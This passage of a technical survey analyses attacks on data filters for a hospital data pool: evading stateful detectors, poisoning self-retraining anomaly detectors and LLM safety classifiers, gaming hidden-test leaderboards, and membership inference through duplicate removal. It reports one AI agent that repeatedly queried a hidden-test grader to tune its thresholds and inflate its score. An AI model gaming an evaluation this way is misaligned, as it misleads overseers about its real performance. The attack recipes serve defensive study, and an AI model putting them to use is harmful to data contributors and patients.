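Two studies from 2026 found new ways past Blacklight. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, present an attack that sees only the model's label, the equivalent of a bare verdict. It works out a promising first direction from the image itself, without spending a query, and then adjusts whole patterns of pixels together, so it needs fewer answers. Blacklight detected none of its attacks. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded it more directly. They scattered small changes across each image so that its fingerprint no longer matched earlier ones, even though the images remained very similar. This takes far less probing than OARS. (Chang also worked on the 2017 malware study.)

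Lee and colleagues propose a replacement with two stages. The first compares images using secret random rounding, which makes the similarity rule harder to work out. The second looks at the model's confidence over a run of similar images. An attacker chooses each query in light of the previous answer, so the confidence drifts over time, whereas in a run of harmless look-alikes it should jump about without a trend. They tested 100 sequences of each kind, every one 50 images long:

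| Detector | Attack sequences flagged (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Camera sequences wrongly flagged (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 53 / 41 | 0 / 0 |
| Two-stage detector | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

OARS never succeeded against the first stage within 50,000 queries. The test used only 20 images from each collection, so the true success rate on each could still be as high as about 14%. The CIFAR-10 result is also hard to interpret because OARS scored 0% there against Blacklight too. Feng's team had reached 82% and 98% with the same two attacks, usually within a few thousand queries, so the 2026 version of OARS was probably weaker. The ImageNet result is more informative because the same attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight but never against the new detector.

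An enclave could adapt the second stage by storing the filter's internal score for each batch and checking whether one contributor's scores rise steadily towards the threshold. But honest contributors' scores do this too. A hospital that fixes a date format, uploads again, and then corrects the units will send several similar batches with steadily better scores. People who submit photographs for labelling have little reason to behave this way, so a data pool would probably have more false alarms than image studies report.

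### Testing what someone else submitted

The memory also leaks private information. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence with Blacklight's design, in which all users share one history. As in the duplicate test from the hospital example, the attacker submits an image, and a rejection suggests that somebody has submitted it before.

The researchers submitted 1,000 of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as if they came from ordinary users. They then submitted all 2,000 and guessed from the rejections which ones the system had seen before. Every guess was right (a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%). A model on its own can't leak this information, because it keeps no record of the images people submit. The attack exposes people who only queried the system and never contributed training data.

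The attacker needs a close copy of the image, so the attack works only on material they already hold or can reconstruct. The perfect score also depends on the images being distinct. Among frames from one video, a rejection would show only that someone had submitted something similar. As in the duplicate test, the attacker gets only one clean try per image.

Adding such a memory to a data filter would make its verdicts depend on earlier submissions. If Q is the record of everything submitted so far, the verdict becomes V(x; D, θ, Q), and even a check against a published blood-pressure range no longer depends only on the submitted data and the range. Q would normally include rejected batches, because a search leaves those behind, so a verdict could expose a hospital's patients to another contributor even if the hospital's upload was rejected.

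A separate memory for each contributor avoids this leak, because nobody's verdict then depends on anyone else's submissions. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such a defence can't withstand an attacker with several accounts. That is less of a problem for four registered hospitals than for a public pool where anyone can open another wallet. Emptying a shared memory every day, as Blacklight does to save space, limits how far back an attacker can look. But it also lets them work out roughly when a similar image was submitted, because a rejection means that someone submitted one since the last reset.

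## An anomaly detector that retrains on what it accepts

Unlike the PDF detectors, many filters can't stay fixed, because honest data change. If the hospitals start treating older patients, a filter fitted to last year's records will reject good new ones. Engineers therefore refit them regularly, often on data the filters have accepted. An attacker can exploit this, because each accepted submission moves the boundary used to judge the next one.

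Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can push one of the simplest detectors of this kind, which security systems use to spot unusual network traffic. It keeps the average c of past data points and accepts a new point x if x lies within a fixed distance r of c. It then updates the average:

c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n

where n is the number of points in its memory and x_old is the point it discards to make room. In the easiest version to analyse, the detector discards a copy of the current average instead of a particular point, so c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

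### Moving the limit from 60 to 75

Suppose the hospitals' filter accepts a batch if its average patient age is within 10 years of a running average. The running average is currently 50, with n = 100. An attacker at hospital D wants the filter to accept batches with an average age of 75, and nobody else is uploading.

The attacker first submits a batch with an average age of 60, the highest the filter allows. This raises the running average by (60 − 50)/100 = 0.1 and the upper limit to 60.1. The attacker submits 60.1 next, and the limit rises to 60.2. After 150 batches, each within the limits when it was submitted, the running average is 65 and a batch at 75 passes. The lower limit has also risen, from 40 to 55, so the filter now rejects a typical honest batch.

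Kloft and Laskov prove that this is the attacker's best strategy: place each point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target. They measure progress as D, the distance the average has moved divided by r. If the attacker supplies all the new data, then after i points

D = i/n.

The example needs D = 1.5, hence 150 batches. A target twice as far beyond the original limit would need 300.

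### What the detector forgets

If the detector never discards anything, each new point counts for less, and the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n). Moving the average by 1.5 radii then takes at least 349 batches instead of 150, and moving it by 3 radii takes about 1,900 instead of 300. But such a detector is also slow to follow honest changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining it. It also keeps any poison it has accepted. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out the same problem in detectors that store old examples and reuse them at every update, because one corrupted example affects all later versions.

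None of the discarding rules that Kloft and Laskov examined stops the attacker when memory is fixed. Discarding a random point gives the same D = i/n on average. They treat discarding the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but in the age example it is worse for the hospitals because the honest batches are discarded first. If those batches all averaged 50, the attacker needs only 93 batches.

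When the detector discarded the new point's nearest neighbour in simulations with 100 initial points, the average still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, even though similar submissions should mostly replace one another under this rule. The attack was slow when each point consisted of only a few measurements. With many measurements, it was even faster than against the version that discards the average, because the points lie further apart and the attacker can replace one with another that is much further in the direction of the attack. A larger memory slows the attack under any of these rules, but only in proportion to its size.

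### When honest data pull the average back

An attacker rarely supplies everything. Let ν (nu) be the attacker's share of new data, and suppose the honest points still centre on the original average. On a typical step, the attacker's points push the average forward by ν/n radii, while the honest ones pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The pull grows with D until the two cancel out, at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. In the age example, the ceilings are:

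| Attacker's share of new batches | Largest expected shift, in radii | Highest average age accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 60.5 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 61.1 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 63.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 70.0 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 75.0 |

These figures assume the filter keeps accepting every honest batch. With a 50% share, the attacker could move the accepted range to 50–70, and the filter would then reject honest batches below 50. Rejected batches can't pull the average back, so the attack could speed up.

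Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α (alpha) on the share of honest data that the detector may reject. If the detector exceeds it, the operator restores a safe earlier version and switches off updates. The ceiling becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With α = 0.5%, the ceiling for a 25% share rises only from 0.333 to 0.340. To use this protection, the hospitals need a trusted set of honest records to measure false rejections on, because a rejection alone doesn't show whether the batch was honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and measuring the false-alarm rate before retraining the detector on them.

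The bound also depends on a steady supply of honest data. If four hospitals upload equally often and one is corrupt, it makes 25% of the uploads, but if the other three pause for a month, it makes 100% of them. In a public pool, a contributor with many wallets can raise ν by submitting more.

### Twenty attacks on a web server

Kloft and Laskov tested the method on real requests to a web server and on attacks from 20 classes, generated with a standard security-testing tool. They fitted the detector to 250 honest requests and set its radius for a false-positive rate of 0.001. The detector discarded nearest neighbours, and the attacker supplied all the new data. They took one attack from each class and counted how many poisoned requests the detector had to accept before it let that attack through.

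The detector eventually accepted every attack. The attacker had to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the initial points, or at most about 88 requests. The average moved about half as fast as the formula D = i/n predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into valid requests. The attacks succeeded quickly because they started close to the boundary. In a related test with 1,000 training points, the attacks started 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside it, compared with 1.5 in the age example.

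Those distances also determine how much of the traffic an attacker must control. According to the formula, the 20 attacks required control of between 5.5% and 15.2% of all new requests. Kloft and Laskov tested the 15.2% prediction by simulating that attack against the version of the detector that discards the average. The attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

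### If the filter stops replying

Acceptance helps this attacker in two ways. It confirms that the last step worked, so the attacker knows where to place the next one, and the detector then retrains on the accepted data, which moves its boundary. Withholding the verdict removes the confirmation, but the boundary still moves.

Kloft and Laskov's attacker doesn't need the confirmation, because they assume the attacker always knows the detector's exact state. Their reason is that anyone who can watch the server's traffic can compute nearly the same average. Inside an enclave, the other hospitals' data are encrypted, so the verdict is far more useful to the attacker. But the limits on D already allow for an attacker who knows everything, so hiding verdicts can't weaken them.

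An attacker without verdicts can compensate by taking smaller steps, but the attack is slower and riskier. In the age example, the attacker could estimate the average from hospital D's own patients and submit batches five years above the estimate instead of ten. If the estimate is right, the attack takes 300 batches instead of 150. The attacker can overestimate the average by up to five years and still have every batch accepted. If the overestimate is larger, the filter will reject batches and the attacker won't know.

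Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, show both uses of acceptance in a neural network. Their detector learns to reproduce normal sensor readings from a water-treatment plant, raises an alert when its reconstruction is too far off, and retrains only on readings that raised no alert. The attacker takes smaller steps after an alert and larger ones after a success. The simpler of their two methods succeeded for all seven target attacks when the detector modelled very short sequences of readings, and for six when it modelled longer ones. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, so they could rehearse the poisoning on a copy without seeing a live verdict.

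The attacks often needed more poisoned data than there was original training data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an earlier study of the same plant's data, had found a similar detector resistant to all ten relevant attacks. Lower alert thresholds helped defend against the attacks, as did running two detectors that modelled sequences of different lengths. On artificial data, one target required five or eight poisoned samples against either detector alone but 62 against the pair. Attackers may not need full knowledge of the system, though. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) presents a limited-knowledge attack on biometric login systems that update a user's stored profile from accepted samples.

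### Clean and poisoned reference data

An attacker can corrupt a filter without a gradual search. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered an attacker who adds all the poison at once, before the defender removes outliers and trains a model. Their filter discards examples too far from their class average. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried pushed the model's error rate above 4% when the filter used the true class averages, but the error rate reached 40% when the filter computed the averages from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. With 5% poison or less, even the filter fitted to the mixture kept the model safe.

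On a collection of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23% even though the filter used the averages of the clean data. The reviews contain tens of thousands of different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is favorable, so an attacker can change a review a lot without moving it far from the average.

Some filters are much easier to corrupt than others. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain that a small cluster of poison can fool a filter that looks for isolated points, because each poisoned point has close neighbours. A few points have much less effect on a filter that uses an overall average. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, found a similar pattern when they fitted 11 detectors to water-plant data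 contaminated with attack readings. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Attack readings equal to 1% of the clean data cut a neural network's score from 0.881 to 0.440 and a nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to 0.335. Four detectors based on broader summaries of the data never lost more than 0.068, even at 10%, although they had been less accurate on clean data. The researchers used clean data to set every alert threshold, so a pool that sets its thresholds on accepted submissions could do worse.

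Newer models have not removed the problem. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter that fine-tunes the language model Llama-7B on the poisoned data and discards the examples the model fits worst. Discarding half the data removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. Self-updating filters are also in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter for a language model that retrains on failures found in live traffic. This shortens the response to a new threat from days to hours, though a person has to confirm each trigger for retraining. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety classifier that retrains on attacks it collects, and found that poisoning 1% of its training data could make it block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless query or miss up to 96% of harmful queries.

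The hospitals could instead freeze the filter and refit it only on data they trust. An attacker could then still search for the filter's threshold but couldn't move it. Freezing doesn't help against poison that already looks normal. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) used a fixed reference model to screen training data for a simulated robot. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the screening scored 0.864 against crude poison but 0.509 against poison designed to be inconspicuous.

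The trusted data also have to be almost perfectly clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested an image filter that relies on 100 clean reference images. The filter caught 99.95% of poisoned images, but only 3.11% when the reference set contained a single poisoned image. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small reference set in which each example is labelled as clean or poisoned. In tests on small photographs, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images for each of three types of attack, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. However, experts must inspect the reference examples one by one. In the enclave, each hospital could inspect only its own records, and a corrupt hospital could label its own poisoned records as clean.

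## Machine learning competitions: repeated submissions against a hidden test set

The filters described so far check whether data look normal. The hospitals could instead check how a batch affects the model's accuracy. The enclave would train the model with the batch included, measure its accuracy on patient records that no contributor can see, and accept the batch if the accuracy was high enough. Poison that made the model less accurate would then be rejected, however normal it looked.

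Machine-learning competitions have for years scored contestants' submissions against hidden data. On Kaggle, a popular competition site, contestants receive test examples without the correct answers (the labels), submit a predicted label for each, and see their score on a public leaderboard. The score uses only some of the hidden labels, and Kaggle keeps the rest for the final ranking. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that Kaggle split the labels because contestants could use repeated scores to reconstruct them.

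An enclave can hide the test questions as well as the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot that runs outside evaluators' confidential questions on a Gemini model inside a GPU enclave, which hides the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. But the enclave still has to release a score, and many scores on the same test leak information about it. By 2024 the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged this risk.

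### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that a contestant can climb a leaderboard without looking at the data. Suppose every label is 0 or 1, and n of them count towards the public score. Their "boosting attack" works as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, choose the label that most of the kept lists give it, and submit the result.

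A random list gets about half the labels right, but its score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The attacker keeps the lists that score above 50%. These average about 50.6% on the public labels, and a majority vote among them increases this small advantage. For example, if three people each answer 60% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 65% of the time. With k = 1,000, the attacker keeps about 500 lists, and their majority vote gets about 61% of the public labels right. At first, the gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

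The attacker has learned nothing about the prediction problem. The kept lists scored well on the public labels by chance, so they have no advantage on labels that weren't used in the score. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were public. The attacker didn't need to know which ones. The public score kept rising, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

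*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) also uses the unlucky lists, because reversing every label in a list that scores 48% produces one that scores 52%. Against 1,000 public labels, this version raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

Rounding the scores doesn't help much. The attack works if scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. In fact, the attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above or below 50%, so an accept-or-reject verdict with a 50% threshold would be enough.

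A contributor to the hospitals' pool chooses training records rather than predictions, so they have less direct control over the score than a competition entrant does. They could still submit many random selections of their records and combine the records that appear most often in high-scoring batches. The combined batch would partly fit the particular patients in the hidden test, so its score would overstate its value. A poisoner could use the inflated score to offset accuracy lost to the poison.

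### The Ladder

Kaggle's main defence is to limit how often contestants can submit. Blum and Hardt propose limiting what they learn from each submission. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows only a contestant's best score, and updates it only when a new submission beats it by a set margin η (eta):

1. Compare the new score s with the displayed best score R.
2. If s is greater than R + η, round s to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new R.
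3. Otherwise, display the old R again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the displayed score is 0.80. Submissions that score 0.793 and 0.807 both leave it at 0.80, so the contestant can't tell which was better. A submission that scores 0.814 raises it to 0.81. The boosting attack needs many lists that the attacker knows are slightly lucky. The Ladder reveals few of them, because each new record is harder to beat.

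Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far, where true accuracy means accuracy on the whole population that the test examples came from. They prove that with a suitable margin the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

whatever strategy the contestant uses. Under Kaggle's system, the boosting attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n). A hundred times as many submissions would make that error ten times as large, but would hardly change the Ladder's bound.

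The cube root comes from balancing two errors that depend on the margin, η. The margin makes the displayed score imprecise, which adds an error of about η. Reducing the margin lets the score rise more often, up to about 1/η times, and each rise gives the contestant information, which adds an error of about √(log k/(ηn)). The two errors balance when η³ is about log k/n. The Ladder therefore needs a large test set. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Zheng calculates that an error of 0.1 requires 1,000 examples and an error of 0.01 requires a million.

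To test the Ladder on real submissions, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin. A new submission must beat the old best by s/√n, where s is now the standard deviation, across the test examples, of the difference between the two submissions' errors. They recalculated the leaderboards for Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition from 1,785 submissions by 200 teams, using 3,600 public and 8,400 private labels. In the top ten of the final ranking, only sixth and eighth place swapped. On the public leaderboard, fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order. These differences were too small to be statistically significant.

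Contestants barely overfitted in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking. The evidence that it resists attack comes from Blum and Hardt's simulation, in which the boosting attack gained no more than would be expected by chance.

Zheng found a different attack that beats the self-adjusting version but not one with a fixed margin. The attacker submits a list of half 0s and half 1s, then swaps one 0 with one 1 in each new submission. When two lists differ in only two places, s is tiny and the margin shrinks to about 1.4/n. Correcting both labels raises the score by 2/n, so the Ladder displays the improvement, which tells the attacker that both labels are now correct.

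### Making the Ladder shaky

The boosting attack fails against a fixed margin because random lists soon stop setting records. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a way for the attacker to keep getting new scores. It works when some examples are so easy that the attacker already knows their labels. The attacker first answers these wrong, then resubmits each random list with more of them corrected until it beats the record. Subtracting the known contribution of the easy examples from the displayed score shows how accurate the random guesses were. Hardt proves that because of this "shifted majority attack", no leaderboard that displays nearly exact scores can have an error that shrinks faster than about n^(−1/3).

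Hardt's fix, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to any new score it displays. The analysis uses differential privacy, which limits how much the answers depend on any one test example and so prevents a contestant from using them to fit a submission closely to the test set. The error bound improves from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4). For 10,000 test examples, these terms are 0.046 and 0.025, although both bounds also include other factors.

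Hardt simulated the simpler majority attack, as a stand-in for the shifted one, with varying numbers of answers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of test examples, removed most of the attack's gain. With 10,000 test examples, that standard deviation would be three percentage points, enough to hide a real improvement of one or two.

### Counting possible histories

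If a filter caps the number of submissions and answers each one with a single bit, the number of answers limits how far anyone can overfit. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) sets out the argument.

If an attacker receives B accept-or-reject answers, there are at most 2^B possible sequences of answers. The attacker may choose each submission based on earlier answers, but once the strategy is fixed, the sequence of answers determines the final submission. The attacker can therefore end up with at most 2^B different models, and in principle someone could list them all before drawing the test set.

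For any one model on that list, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its accuracy on n random test examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε (here an error, not a privacy setting):

Pr[difference > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The chance that this happens to at least one model on the list is at most 2^B times as large. Setting that larger number equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

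ε = √((B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the test score is within 3.0 percentage points of the true accuracy after 20 answers, and within 8.4 points after 200. If each answer can take v values instead of two, v^B replaces 2^B. A three-decimal score, which can carry as much information as ten verdicts, therefore counts as about ten answers:

| Answers allowed | Largest error with accept or reject | Largest error with three-decimal scores |
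|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 200 | 8.4 points | 26 points |

The accept-or-reject bound isn't far above what an attacker can achieve. With 200 one-bit answers and a threshold at 50%, the bound is 8.4 points, and Zheng's version of the boosting attack would gain about 4.5.

One-bit answers give little protection unless their number is limited. Zheng considers a leaderboard that hides scores and shows only ranks. The attacker submits a random list of labels from one account and the same list with one label changed from another. Whichever list ranks higher has that label right. The attacker then uses the lower-ranked account to submit the better list with another label changed, and sees whether that account moves ahead. Repeating this for every label gives a perfect score after about n submissions. For n = 10,000, the bound after that many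 submissions is 59 percentage points, more than the 50 that separate random guessing from a perfect score.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a one-bit Ladder that reports only whether a submission improved on the best so far. It stops after 50 submissions or seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the limit of seven leaves only about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 50 bits. With 5,000 test examples, the bound at the seventh improvement is 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for 50 unrestricted one-bit answers.

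The one-bit replies hindered honest users little in the experiments. AI agents built on Claude developed models for eight datasets and did at least as well with one-bit answers as with full scores. The agents had training data to learn from, as a hospital would, but a hospital trying to find out why its upload failed might still want the score.

All these bounds concern overfitting to what the test measures, and assume the test examples are a random sample of the relevant patients. The test can miss a backdoor entirely. Suppose a poisoned batch teaches the model to label as healthy any scan with a small white square in the corner. If none of the 10,000 test scans has a white square, the model's score can be perfectly accurate while the backdoor works every time. A poisoner who leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged may not need to learn anything about the test and could pass on the first attempt.

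### Overfitting without an attacker

Ordinary contestants seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a contest to detect backdoors in AI models and compares scores on a repeatedly used test with scores on a separate hidden set. In the examples it examined, repeated use of the test gave no significant advantage.

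As an explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who react only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi point out that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. They prove that, in the worst case, reliably tracking the best submission requires a test set that grows with √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k. If the number of criteria is fixed, growth with log k is enough.

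They also ran an attack on four sets of language-model tests. Each submission sent every question at random to one of two models, and the attacker combined the submissions by majority vote. One leaderboard showed the attacker only new record averages. The other showed a submission's separate task scores, but only if no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The attacker made up to 32,768 submissions. On average across the four sets, the attacker finished first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on the first leaderboard and 95% on the second. A data pool that calculated several component scores on hidden records could have the same weakness.

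Automated contestants may also be less restrained than people. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent running on glm-5.2 that wrote a program to call a hidden-test grader 128 times and kept the classifier thresholds that scored best. Much of the agent's reported lead over earlier results came from this tuning, though an automated judge marked the submission as valid.

### Thirty accounts on the ImageNet server

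A limit on submissions works only if contestants can't get around it by opening new accounts. Zheng shows that with M accounts per contestant, the Ladder's error bound grows to the order of (M log k/n)^(1/3). Someone who uses a new account for every submission sees a score each time, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

In May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group in its image-recognition challenge had used several accounts to evade a limit of two test submissions a week. In a fuller statement on June 2, ImageNet identified the group as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of those submissions in five days in March.

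The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team choose whichever of many nearly identical models happens to score best, which gives a small but possibly significant advantage, and use the test results to decide which methods to develop next. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake.

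The organisers could connect the accounts to one team and impose a penalty. An enclave can count each account's answers automatically, but it needs some way to tell that thirty accounts belong to one contributor. Under the history-counting bound with 10,000 test examples, the possible error is 3.0 points for one account with 20 one-bit answers. Thirty such accounts give their owner 600 answers, which raises the possible error to 14.5 points.

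### Testing 27 models in private

A contestant can also benefit from chance without breaking a submission limit, by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous models' answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the Arena didn't require providers to publish every result. Even if all the variants were equally good, the highest of several noisy scores would on average be too high.

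To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.)

LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the two scores' margins of error overlap, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimated the gain from selecting the best variant at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive.

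The overlapping margins don't answer the objection, since a provider that publishes only the higher score benefits from such chance differences. The point about new votes is stronger, because later voters ask new questions and an inflated score should therefore fall over time. A fixed hidden test would keep giving the same inflated result.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a released model's score "provisional" if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label once the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The hospitals could take a similar precaution by keeping a second set of test records that is never used to produce verdicts for contributors. The enclave would use it once, after the pool closes, to check whether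 the accepted batches still improve the model.

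## Duplicate removal that reveals whether a record is present

Even if the hospitals withheld every verdict, a duplicate check could expose their patients, because the trained model shows traces of what the filter removed. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this leak on image classifiers. They assume an attacker who can add a few images to the training set and query the finished model, but who never sees the filter's verdicts.

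### A copy with the wrong label

An attacker who wants to know whether a particular photograph of a cat is in the training set can submit an identical copy labelled "truck". The filter compares only the images, so it treats the two as duplicates. If the original is there, the filter deletes the attacker's copy before training. If it isn't, the copy stays, and the model learns to label the photograph "truck". The attacker later shows the model the photograph, and a confident "truck" means the original was absent.

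The wrong label makes the result easy to interpret. A model can usually label a photograph of a cat correctly without having trained on it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the photograph was in the training set. But it will rarely answer "truck" unless it has memorised the attacker's copy. Confidence also varies between training runs, so the attacker trains stand-in models with and without the copy and checks which group the real model resembles.

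The attack works best against filters that delete every copy of a duplicated image, which is the simplest rule to program. Other filters keep one copy, effectively at random. The attacker's copy is then kept half the time even when the original is present, so a single copy can identify only about half the members without false alarms.

An enclave that checks uploads as they arrive would probably keep the first copy of each record. It would then always remove a later copy of an accepted record, so the attacker would no longer depend on chance. An attacker who obtained a scan and uploaded it first with the wrong diagnosis could also make the filter reject the genuine record.

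### Eight near-copies that don't match each other

Many filters also remove near-duplicates. The experiments used imagededup, an open-source program that turns each image into a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. By default, the program counts two images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9.

Submitting more identical copies doesn't help the attacker, because the copies match each other and the filter removes them whether or not the target is present. The attacker needs images that each match the target but don't match one another. Debenedetti's team call this arrangement a hub and spokes. If the target's list is (1, 0, 0, …) and the threshold is α, the first two spokes are

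e₁ = (α, √(1 − α²), 0, 0, …)

e₂ = (α, 0, √(1 − α²), 0, …)

and each further spoke puts its second number in a new position. To get the similarity of two lists of length 1, one multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Each spoke has a similarity of α = 0.9 with the target, just enough to count as a duplicate. Two spokes overlap only in the first position, so their similarity is α² = 0.81, which is too low.

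The attacker then adjusts the pixels of an image until the program assigns it a list close to the required one. A small checkerboard in the corner of each image makes it easier for the model to memorise.

The eight spokes match nothing when the target is absent, so the filter keeps them all. If the target is present, all eight belong to one group of duplicates, and a filter that keeps one image per group leaves at most one spoke. The attacker therefore has to distinguish eight surviving images from one or none, which is far easier than drawing a conclusion from a single copy that might have survived by chance.

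The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold exactly. Spokes built for a guess g work if the real threshold is above g² and no higher than g, so a guess of 0.9 works for any threshold above 0.81 and up to 0.9. Even when the guess was up to 2% off, an average of about six spokes survived when the target was absent and one when it was present. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that randomising the threshold would not be a good defence.

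### From 3% of members to 98%

The researchers picked 250 targets from the CIFAR-10 image dataset and made one to eight copies of each. Every training set contained a random half of the dataset plus the attacker's copies, so each target had a 50% chance of being a member. For comparison, they ran the standard attack by Carlini and colleagues, which plants nothing and queries the model about the target itself. The table shows the share of members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

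| Duplicate removal | Standard attack | Best attack with planted copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.3% (eight copies) |
| Delete all | 2.7% | 98.0% (one copy) |
| Keep one, exact matches only | 2.7% | 40.9% (one copy) |
| Keep one, near matches included | 2.9% | 90.4% (eight copies) |

Planted copies help a little even without a filter, because mislabelled copies make a model reveal more about the original. The rest of the increase comes from duplicate removal. The coin toss imposes a limit of about 50%. The 40.9% rate is close to that limit, and the spokes more than double the rate.

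The attacker must already have the target image, so the attack reveals only that the image was in the training set. In the cancer-clinic pool, however, that alone would reveal a diagnosis.

### What a direct answer would save the attacker

If the system returns a "rejected as duplicate" message, an attacker can find out before training begins whether a record is present, and no longer needs stand-in models, a wrong label or a model that memorises its training data. They can also find the similarity threshold by running a binary search on pairs of their own records.

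Better cryptography can't remove this leak. In *xDup*, Rausch, Chatel and Lueks (2026) built a system that lets aid organisations check whether a new recipient has already registered elsewhere, without showing one another their lists. It tolerates spelling mistakes and missed only 0.6% of duplicates in a test on artificial records. But Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could register under another person's details to find out whether that person receives aid, and that a compromised field team could do the same for a long list of names. They consider both risks inherent in any duplicate check, and say only a limit on the number of queries can contain the risk from a compromised team.

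A duplicate check can also reveal something the attacker doesn't know about a record. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack on text filters, which commonly delete any run of k words (strictly, word fragments) that appears in more than one document. Suppose the attacker knows all of a patient's form except the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker writes k short texts. Each text places a different k-word stretch of the form, with that diagnosis filled in, between two unusual phrases, A and B, that the attacker uses only for that diagnosis.

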